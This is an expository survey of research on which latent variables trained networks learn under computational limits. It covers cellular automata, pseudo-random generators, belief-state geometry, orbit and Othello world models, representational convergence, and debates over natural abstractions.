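Rule 54, like the Game of Life, produces gliders. Finzi and colleagues tested whether more compute leads networks to simulate the rule directly instead of relying on a catalogue of such patterns. They compared two networks that predicted the row 64 steps ahead, one that output only that row and one that first wrote out every fourth row along the way.

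At low compute, direct prediction gave a shorter total description than the step-by-step network, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, as one would expect if a short simulation had replaced a long list of special cases. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight rows had no advantage over direct prediction.

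The drop is good evidence that more compute can make the best model shorter. The evidence that the direct network represents gliders is much weaker, because nobody checked. Its description could have grown through any collection of shortcuts. The step-by-step network's training data also included the intermediate rows, so the network didn't discover them. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where direct simulation is usually out of reach.

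They found a clearer case of a network losing the generator's state with the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They had a language model predict the state so far ahead that small errors would have grown by a factor of about 10^13. Giving the model the starting state, to ten bits of precision per coordinate, hardly changed its loss or its estimated epiplexity. The equations imply a butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, though they don't describe it explicitly. The model did learn this region and how often the system visits each part of it.

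### Looking inside the networks

Networks do sometimes recover the generator's own rule. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used rule 150, which sets each cell to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. Gray withheld the correct output for one of the eight three-cell patterns. Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer, because changing any one cell reverses the output. The network could still learn the correct output because it predicted four steps in a row, and a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells that Gray did grade.

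Only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing output within 50 passes through the data. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs recovered it on patterns where runs had failed at first. In a related experiment with another rule, networks that predicted one step at a time did no better than a constant guess on the hidden patterns.

Gray then examined two fully successful networks and found that the XOR became readable only after the second layer. A polynomial fitted to their outputs also matched XOR exactly, but it has eight coefficients and can fit any table of eight outputs, so the match only confirms which function the networks compute. Gray notes that different circuits could compute the same function. The training method also helped, since it fed the network's predictions back in as the next input, as the automaton does with its own output.

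Networks trained on number generators have found quite different variables. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the last by the formula

x′ = (ax + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and so on. If m is a known power of two and the sequence visits every value before repeating, three consecutive numbers are enough to work out a and c. The gap between the second and third is a times the gap between the first and second, and one can divide by that first gap because it is always odd.

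The networks studied in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) instead use repetition in the binary digits. In such a sequence, the last digit repeats every 2 steps, the last two every 4, and the last k every 2^k. In the example, the remainders after division by 4, which give the last two binary digits, run 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2. A one-layer network trained with m = 2,048 looks back by the largest available power of two, copies the digits that must match, and uses other earlier numbers to predict the rest.

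Its accuracy therefore rises in steps, each time the context doubles, instead of becoming perfect after three numbers. Tao and colleagues checked the mechanism by blocking attention to all but the most strongly attended position. The network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. Its internal representation also groups numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of two.

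In this case each output is the generator's full state, so the state is visible. The network re-encodes it in digits that suit prediction, and copying those digits requires no estimate of a or c. Limited capacity may not be why the network copies digits without estimating a and c, since *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer with one attention head that runs a linear congruential generator. But running a generator is easier than identifying one from its output.

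When m also varied between sequences, the networks needed at least three layers. One attention head in a trained network did track this parameter of the generator. It picked out the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of m. On a sequence with m = 2,048, Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with m = 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads never had this effect, which is strong evidence that the network uses the estimate.

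In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which update a hidden state by the same formula but then scramble its digits and output only some of them. The transformers learned to predict generators whose multipliers and increments they had not seen in training, for m up to 2^22. They needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90% accuracy, or roughly 1,000 for the largest m. A brute-force search could in principle identify the parameters and the state from about five outputs, but the computation it needs grows as m^2.5, far faster than the network's.

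These are not cryptographic generators, so the results don't conflict with the theorems about pseudorandomness. The default generator in the numerical library NumPy belongs to the same family and has a 128-bit state. If the trend continued to that size, a network would need about 2^63 outputs.

It remains unclear whether the networks reconstruct the hidden state. Their representations group output numbers whose binary digits match after rotation, which reflects the rotation that the generator applies. A network trained on several types of generator, without being given labels for them, also represented the types differently by the 128th output. Tao and Barkeshli say that the mechanism is not yet fully explained.

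Success also depended on the order of training. For m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch was still at about 4% accuracy on the 640th number when the training budget ran out. A network that first learned the generator with m = 2^18, then trained on the larger one with a few sequences from the smaller mixed in, reached 97%.

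## Whether trained models settle on the same latents

If computation limits which latents a reasoner can use, latents that take little computation to infer from the input should recur across trained models. Latents that require an extensive search to infer should be missing or replaced by shortcuts. A model with more computing power should sometimes use different latents from a weaker one trained on the same data.

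These expectations have not been proved for networks. The nearest theorem covers latents that quick programs can read from each observable, and it applies only if no quick test can tell two models' predictions apart. A network may predict too poorly to meet that condition, or it may hold the information in a form that researchers don't recognise.

### Belief states

A hidden Markov model generates data by moving at random among hidden states and emitting a token at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Write η for the current belief, as a row of probabilities, and T(x) for the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

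η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the starting position and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees 10 instead knows only that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, which are equally likely. Both observers give even odds on the next token, but they disagree about the one after it.

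An optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, even if they imply the same next token. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, formalizes this requirement. Many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, but the distinctions between histories are the same for all of them, so any two optimal predictors must agree on these distinctions.

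This assumes that the predictor has time to compute its beliefs. Suppose each weather broadcast uses a new key, which is part of the hidden state. Alice's belief soon settles on the right key, while Bob's never does.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn belief states that take little computation. Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a transformer to predict the next token, then looked for the fractal in its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear map from the 64 numbers at each position to the probabilities of the three hidden states reproduced the fractal. The map still reproduced it on held-out data when they fitted it to only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

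The second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1 and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), compared with 31% for distances between next-token odds. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

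Training didn't have to produce this result. Shai and colleagues cite Rick Goldstein's hand-built transformer, which predicts the second source perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. They also cite Keenan Pepper's finding that recurrent networks learn the same geometry as transformers.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, with no further training. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Across 40 sources, linear maps from the models' activity recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Predictions became much worse when the activity encoding the belief was replaced with activity encoding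 an unrelated one, so the models were using the encoded belief to predict.

This is good evidence that latents needing little computation recur across models, but weak evidence about latents that need a lot. Updating a belief over a few hidden states takes only a few multiplications, and the researchers chose sources that the models could already predict well. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, may have used a shortcut, because on 6 of the 10 sources in one family and 4 of 10 in another it did no better than a rule that looks only at the last letter.

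### How architecture shapes the beliefs

Belief updating happens step by step, since each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer's attention layer combines all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference.

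Immediately after the attention step, the network's activity formed a fractal of the wrong shape. It closely matched a simplified update that starts from the long-run probability of each hidden state S and adds a separate correction for each token z seen so far:

P(S) + Σ [P(S|z) − P(S)].

Each correction is calculated as if its token were the only one seen. It is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two hidden states. With x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a token three steps back counts about a sixth as much as the current one. The rest of the layer then adjusts this approximation to nearly the correct shape.

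When x is above one third, the factor is negative and the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the belief states and predicted less well. Adding a second head fixed both problems. The data were the same, so this is a small but direct example of extra capacity changing what a network represents.

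Training also favours some latents over others. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the networks' activity. Wider networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, also tracked the processes separately.

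Tracking the processes separately loses nothing here because they are independent. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that looks unlikely for one process may well be noise, so it should count for less in the beliefs about the other four. An optimal predictor must therefore track the processes together. Yet at every noise level, the networks first settled on about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels, they later added dimensions and predicted better.

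For a while, the networks agreed on latents that were not the best for the data. Recurrent networks showed a similar but weaker tendency. Agreement between trained models can therefore reflect how networks learn.

How the data are recorded can also affect whether a network learns separate latents. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks kept separate beliefs about each agent, which linear maps recovered with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a different one moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new belief. But merging some of the recorded behaviours into broader categories could destroy the separation. The paper also proves that any joint process over two data streams can be described as two interacting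 agents, so a two-agent description alone doesn't show that the source has two parts.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999.

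They tested how the network learned new tasks instead of looking inside it. If its world model contained the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it should quickly learn to predict other quantities that depend on them. When they trained it further on small datasets of such quantities, it generalised poorly. It made similar predictions for very different physical states and different predictions for very similar ones.

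In another test, the network received 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its output. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true physical state.

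Part of this test may be unfair. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. The force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the orbit contains very little information about the size of the force. Acceleration would have been a fairer target because it doesn't depend on the planet's mass. This problem doesn't explain the poor results in our own solar system, where the sample of true forces provided information about each planet's mass.

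Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in the board game Othello with five architectures, including recurrent networks. About 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The researchers then trained the networks on new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and scored how consistently each network gave the same answer for two games that had reached the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained transformer. Networks tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves. A network trained to draw the board often drew a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

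This looks like a shortcut. The networks failed to rely on the Othello board as a latent, even though a short program can quickly work it out from the list of moves, so the difficulty of inferring the board didn't force the shortcut on them. The recurrent networks failed too, although they process moves one at a time, so the parallel structure of transformers can't be the whole explanation.

Other researchers have found the state of the Othello board in a transformer's activations. The two results are compatible because the methods test different things. Fitting a linear map to the activations tests whether a network contains a quantity, while training the network further tests whether it uses that quantity to learn something new. The same latents could therefore appear in different models without guiding how those models generalise.

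### The same orbits with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear map recovered the positions with an R² of only 0.86.

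Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They gave the network the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training to make it robust. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well linear maps recovered two kinds of latent.

| Past positions available | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
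|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network appears to compute forces, as Newton did, when given two positions, and to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100. Relaxing the limit made its long-range predictions more accurate but apparently moved it away from the variables of the program that generated the data.

These latents are nearly equivalent by the standard of the theorems, however. The sun's pull has the same strength throughout the dataset, so the current position determines the force. Two exact positions and the time between them determine the ellipse. A short, quick program can therefore compute either latent from the information the other network has. The linear maps mainly detect which quantity a network has already computed. Noise does make a difference, because 100 noisy positions determine the ellipse much better than two do.

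This experiment also changes how much data the network sees for each prediction. A more direct test of computation would keep the number of positions fixed and vary the number of layers or reasoning steps. The Mess3 experiment with a second attention head comes closer to that test, and so does Finzi and colleagues' comparison of direct and step-by-step prediction at different compute budgets.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

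*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the broadest form of convergence, that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

For each input, they find the k other inputs that each of two models represents most similarly to it. Their main measure is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

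One argument for convergence is that a larger network can represent more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. But when computation is limited, the best model can change with the compute budget, so networks might pass through several representations as they grow.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can raise some similarity scores. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tests whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Its score for two unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher by chance in deeper networks because they have more pairs.

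To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the similarity each time. They then counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. For example, if that percentile is 0.4 and the real score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, chance gives an overlap of only about 1%, so there was little to correct. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

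Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of this conclusion. They show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, so wider convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that, besides differing in scale, one kind of measure compares the identities of neighbours while the other compares amounts of similarity, so different results need not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

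### What similarity scores can detect

None of these scores identifies a latent. Suppose two networks represent drinks, and both place drinks of different colours far apart. One also places drinks of different strengths slightly apart, while the other doesn't represent strength at all. Each drink will still have mostly the same neighbours in both networks. Two networks can therefore score highly even if one lacks a latent, as long as that latent has little effect on distances.

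The score can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it measures whether two representations are arranged alike rather than whether anyone can translate between them. In example A, Alice's latent is s and Bob's is f(s), where f is a one-way permutation. An idealised f scatters nearby strings at random, so the two latents' neighbours would match only by chance and the score would be close to zero, even though unlimited reasoners consider the latents equivalent. A low score may be right for limited reasoners, but it would be just as low if f scattered the strings in a way that was easy to undo.

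*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for shared content if they have no separate test of what a representation is about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

### Shared data or a shared world

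Models may also agree because people chose their training data. People photograph objects of a size that interests them, from angles they prefer, and write captions about what they find worth mentioning. A vision model and a language model could both pick up these choices without finding anything that a differently placed observer would find. Agreement may also come from the few architectures and similar training methods that most of the models share.

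Some of Huh and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. The vision models most similar to language models were CLIP models, which had learned to match images with text, and they became less similar after further training to classify images. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, and the combination worked well. The two networks had learned from different image collections, but both collections consisted of photographs that people had taken.

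The theorem about natural latents is compatible with the shared-data explanation. It assumes that both reasoners assign the same probabilities to the observables, so it predicts agreement between models that learn from similar data. The dispute is whether models would still agree if their data came from different sensors or a different selection of scenes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the effects of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. An agent that chooses its own actions could gather data that no person had selected.

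A test in a simulated world would be cleaner because the experimenter would know the latents. One sensor could record light from each scene and another could record sound. Some latents would be quick to compute from either recording, while others would require a long search. One group of networks would train on randomly chosen scenes, and another on scenes that a simulated photographer preferred. The photographer's selection would have to keep the shared latents varying and keep the two recordings independent given those latents. Otherwise, it would change which latents are natural.

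If networks converge because of the world itself, those with different sensors, scenes and architectures should still share the latents that take little computation. If they converge because of what people select for the training data, they should agree less when trained on differently chosen scenes. If they converge because of architecture or training, similar networks should also agree on latents that don't suit the data, as they did early in training on the noisy tokens.

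Researchers could use the same world to test the effect of computation. Suppose inferring one latent takes a search of about a million steps. Networks that can't do that much computation should fail to represent the latent, however much data they are trained on. Networks with more layers or reasoning steps should be able to represent it when trained on the same scenes, although training may still fail to teach them the search.

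## Whether naturalness depends on the observer

Physicists usually describe a box of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature rather than by the position and velocity of every molecule. Wentworth uses this as his main example of a natural abstraction because he expects any observer to arrive at the same few quantities. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update*, he calls the information available at a distance "more a property of the universe than of the observer", like the conservation of energy. If he is right, limits on computation should make little difference to such concepts.

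### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares physical processes to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually arrives garbled. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2 and so on the later ones, each of which depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M0 and Mn can't rise as n grows, because no message can contain more information about the original than its predecessor did. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must level off, after which each step preserves nearly all the remaining information about M0.

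The theorem also describes what kind of information can survive. If Mn and Mn+1 provide exactly the same information about M0, then any two messages that occur together imply the same probabilities for M0. The list of those probabilities is therefore a quantity f(Mn) that always equals a quantity g(Mn+1), and it contains all the surviving information. An exact natural latent requires the same kind of constraint between its observables.

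For a gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Wentworth argues that chaotic collisions eventually wipe out everything an early snapshot reveals about a late one, except quantities that never change: the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Temperature, density and pressure carry the same information.

The constraint only needs to hold in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, throws the third away, cuts two more to match each of the new ones, and so on. Suppose each cut has an independent error of about 1 mm. No string's length determines another's, but the average length of a generation changes less and less as the number of strings grows, and its typical error never exceeds 1 mm. If each generation had only one string, the typical error would reach 10 mm after 100 cuts.

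One commenter considers the mathematics close to a tautology, because the probabilities of M0 given Mn are enough for predicting M0 and eventually converge. The theorem gives no method for finding quantities such as pressure. It also covers only what can be inferred about one fixed source from distant layers, whereas an abstraction should summarise a nearby object for predictions about many distant ones. These are fair criticisms of the theorem as a general account of concepts, but they matter less for the gas, since physicists already know which quantities it conserves.

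Conservation alone does not make a quantity a natural latent, as a comment on *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* illustrates. Suppose that, in a long row of random coins, a random selection is turned over at each step, but always an even number. The parity of the heads (whether their number is odd or even) never changes. But parity is not redundant across the coins, because hiding one coin leaves it completely uncertain. It doesn't mediate between them either, because anyone who knows the parity and all the coins but one can work out the last. The energy of a gas approximately meets both conditions, since any large sample of molecules reveals it. Parity also meets both if the observables are instead the whole row at two widely separated times, so whether it is a natural latent depends on how one divides the data.

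### Where the lost information goes

A gas of perfectly elastic balls is deterministic and reversible, so each snapshot determines every other. If the gas is simulated with a finite number of possible states, which keeps the amount of information finite, the mutual information between the first snapshot and the nth never falls. The telephone theorem is still true, but the summary it gives, f(Mn) = g(Mn+1), is the entire starting state, including the exact position and velocity of every ball. Running the laws backwards from either Mn or Mn+1 recovers that state.

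The gas example therefore needs noise or a limit on the observer. Quantum effects might supply the noise, but in the AXRP interview Filan said he accepts the many-worlds interpretation, in which quantum mechanics is also deterministic and reversible. He asked why anyone inside such a world would be uncertain about it. Wentworth replied that information is lost between the gas and the observer's measurements. A ruler can't measure a ball's position to the nanometre, and after enough collisions a difference of one nanometre changes where all the balls are.

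Wentworth develops this answer in *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*. With the balls' positions written in binary, an observer at first knows the leading digits well and the later ones hardly at all. Collisions then mix the digits. The observer's information survives as relations between digits, just as learning that two hidden coins match reveals nothing about either coin alone. To show how few unknown bits it takes to make an output almost unpredictable, he considers a random function with a million input bits and one output bit. For almost every such function, someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits has less than a trillionth of a bit of information about the output.

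More intelligence does not help with this problem. Heninger (2023) calculates that anyone who knows a pinball's starting position to within the width of an atom can predict its path to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces. The error must therefore grow about fivefold per bounce, so a measurement a thousand times more precise would add only about four bounces. In air, a molecule collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its direction by a hundred or more. Predicting the gas's motion for one second would require knowing each starting coordinate to tens of billions of binary digits.

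This is good support for Wentworth's claim in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that even a superintelligence would be left with the conserved quantities. Observers with very different instruments would all reach the same summary after waiting nearly the same short time, and the argument does not depend on any limit to their computing power.

It does assume that nobody can get the exact state another way. Wentworth told Filan that an observer is part of the world, and that the atoms in one person can't encode their own state and the state of everything else unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. Filan asked whether thermodynamics implies that the universe began in a low-entropy state. Wentworth said it didn't, as far as he knew. Filan suggested that such a state would be easy to encode, and they moved on without discussing the suggestion.

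Filan's suggestion deserves more attention, since physicists commonly do assume a low-entropy beginning to explain the second law of thermodynamics. Low entropy alone leaves many exact states possible. But if the beginning was simple enough to state exactly, and the laws are deterministic, the universe's present state has a short description consisting of the laws, the beginning and the time elapsed. A person could store that description but never compute the present state from it. The limit on precision would then come from a limit on computation, as it does for Bob and the encrypted weather.

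Predicting the gas from its exact state alone would still be slow. A litre of air has roughly 10^32 collisions a second, so a computer that processed a billion billion collisions a second would need about three million years to simulate one second of the gas's motion. No general method can answer some questions about motion. *Classical billiards can compute* (2025) proves that a ball on a two-dimensional table can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether the ball's path repeats. That result concerns unlimited stretches of time, and one can still calculate the ball's path over a fixed number of bounces from its exact starting state.

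### Sensors and goals

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation with Wentworth, Soto (2024) suggests that pressure is useful only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the position of one particular particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth argues that someone who wants to predict one gas particle's position much later can do no better than use the gas's pressure, volume and temperature, because ordinary measurements of the gas contain nothing else that helps. If the person wanted only the tenth binary digit of that position, no summary would beat guessing, so they would need no abstraction. Observers can choose which detectable differences between states to ignore, but not which differences they can detect.

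Soto concludes that natural abstractions depend on the observer's sensors. Wentworth agrees but expects the dependence to shrink as agents become more capable. In some games, players don't learn how to win until late, so they do well to gather resources and information useful for many possible goals. An agent in that position has reason to learn whichever abstractions its environment offers. Soto adds that agents can build instruments, such as thermal cameras, to track quantities their senses miss. He finds it plausible that agents' abstractions would converge as a result, but would like quantitative arguments for this.

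A harder problem, which Soto raises in *Why does generalization work*, is that the case for tracking pressure assumes that one already tracks other large-scale quantities. Pressure helps to predict temperature, or whether a person in the room will survive, but these are large-scale too. A universe that looks random to us might contain complex patterns, even observers, that group its states differently. Our own universe would look random if someone shuffled all the positions in space.

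The definition of a natural latent avoids part of this circularity because it is based on what two observables share and doesn't mention usefulness. But someone still has to choose the observables. The best reply is that physics is local. Neighbouring regions affect each other directly and distant ones only through what lies between, which favours dividing a gas into chunks of space over scattered sets of points. In a universe shuffled so that its laws are no longer local, a reasoner with unlimited computation could search for the rearrangement that makes them local again, but one with limited computation might never find it.

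Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that two systems will share abstractions only if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue, and a tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history will not form the concept of Bulgaria.

Harwood also describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, in which a player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly using a separate rule for each pixel, but one that has to be short will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the score instead rewards a white rim around a black centre, an equally short program will use "rim" and "centre". Harwood says that if the hypothesis of natural abstractions has to exclude all such differences, it is little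 more than the claim that identical systems agree.

In reply, Wentworth agrees that the environments must be similar, but not that the goals and constraints must be. Convergence does require goals that reward general abilities and a system that acquires them. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions, with weaker agents using a subset of them. An agent could reason correctly without them, but might then need exponentially more computation or data.

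This reply makes the claim partly about computing limits, because an unlimited reasoner has no reason to prefer what takes less computation. Weaker agents also don't always use a subset of the abstractions that stronger agents use. For example, the deep string d, copied into two records, is a substantial latent for a reasoner with a deadline but an empty one for a reasoner without a deadline. It is an open question whether ordinary environments contain anything similar.

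An agent's goals can also become part of other agents' environment. Another commenter points out that if Harwood's two players shared one board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

In her comment on the example of the bar, Kosoy argues that real categories are partly "value-laden", because agents care more about features that affect their decisions. She suggests that rate-distortion theory, which studies the shortest descriptions that keep errors acceptably small, might capture some of this. Which errors matter would then depend on the agent. Wentworth gives a similar example in the interview, where he says it is more useful to think of a whale as a fish when asking about its body shape, and as a mammal when asking about its metabolism or genes.

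### Laws for limited observers

Wolfram's *Observer Theory* gives the observer a larger role. In his account, observing something means treating many of its states as equivalent. A piston does this physically. Countless molecules hit it, but it responds only to their total push, because its internal forces are strong enough to make it move as one object.

Wolfram combines this with computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems no method predicts the outcome with much less work than running the system step by step. An observer who does far less computation than a gas can't trace its molecules and has to treat their detailed motion as random. He derives the laws of fluids and the second law of thermodynamics from this mismatch. He also claims that general relativity and quantum mechanics follow from two features of observers like us: we are computationally bounded, and we believe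 we persist through time.

The explanation of the gas is plausible and fits the results on pseudorandomness, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for computing how an ordinary gas evolves. The wider claims about physics are much more speculative. Wolfram also doesn't specify how bounded an observer has to be, so his theory can't predict which laws would change for an observer with a million times more computing power. He holds that irreducible systems always contain some pockets where prediction is easy. If there are many such pockets, two observers with the same computing power could rely on different ones.

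### Levels hidden by complexity

Temperature may be easy to find in the motion of molecules, but other high-level quantities may not be. In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that scientists may be unable to explain some high-level regularities in terms of physics, even if everything is physical.

They imagine an animal that always moves its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Researchers can record all 60 of its neurons, each of which is on or off. Almost every trial produces a new pattern, and the researchers can find nothing that distinguishes the patterns for red from those for green. They can't list all 2^60 possible patterns, which outnumber the seconds since the Big Bang. The researchers can therefore read the colour from the stimulus and from the movement, but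 not from the neurons that connect them.

Herzog and colleagues distinguish such a barrier from noise. Strong noise would also make the brain impossible to decode, but it would break the link between colour and movement. A barrier hides the information while the animal keeps behaving reliably, as a cipher hides a message that its recipient can still read. Temperature presented no barrier because a simple rule groups the microscopic states. In a simple gas, states with the same average energy per atom have the same temperature.

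A large number of possible patterns doesn't by itself make a rule hard to learn. Suppose the colour depends on whether an odd number of neurons in some unknown group are on. No single neuron's state helps predict the colour, but about 70 recordings and a standard method for solving linear equations would identify the group. One of the paper's examples of an unlearnable rule, a logical formula made of three alternatives, is hard to learn only if the learner must write the answer in that form, and an equivalent form is easy to learn. The argument is stronger for cryptographic functions, which are hard to learn in any form if the usual assumptions hold.

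The paper's real-world example is Huntington's disease. The number of repeats in one gene correlates strongly with the severity of the symptoms, but researchers have found no comparable predictor in the brain. They may just not have found it yet. Herzog and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a barrier exists in a given case, although a successful explanation proves that one doesn't.

### An encrypted mind

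Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the result is encrypted too. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Taylor (2025) uses it to argue that a mind could contain facts that nobody could feasibly work out from physics.

The argument assumes that a computer program can be conscious. Running the program under encryption, with the key beside the computer, shouldn't change that, because anyone can use the key to recover the ordinary program's exact output. Taylor credits this thought experiment to Scott Aaronson. Moving the key a centimetre further away shouldn't matter either, and one can repeat that step until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't affect the mind, because the mind has no way to detect the loss.

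The encrypted mind would then have beliefs that someone who knew the exact physical state of the universe could not efficiently work out. Taylor uses "efficiently" to mean in polynomial time on the most powerful computer that physics allows, presumably a quantum one.

Taylor sees three possibilities. It may be impossible to compute the mind's contents efficiently, even from everything that is real. Reality may have more computing power than physics does. Or reality may contain high-level information that a microscopic description leaves out. Taylor favours the last two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

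One commenter objects that the same reasoning would apply to a rainbow. Computing how it looks to an observer from the exact state of the air and light may be infeasible, but that state still determines the appearance. Taylor replies that the rainbow may not be infeasible to compute, and that any good explanation has to cover both cases. Asked why polynomial time should matter, Taylor answers that some reasonably efficient process must produce our experiences, so a hard computation has to happen somewhere.

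The commenter is right that something being hard to compute doesn't mean the world contains anything extra. If x is the exact physical state and b is a list of the mind's beliefs, then K(b|x) can be small while K^t(b|x) is large, just as a one-way permutation's output determines an input that nobody can feasibly recover. A computationally limited reasoner who learned b would have to store it as additional information, while an unlimited one could derive it from x with almost none.

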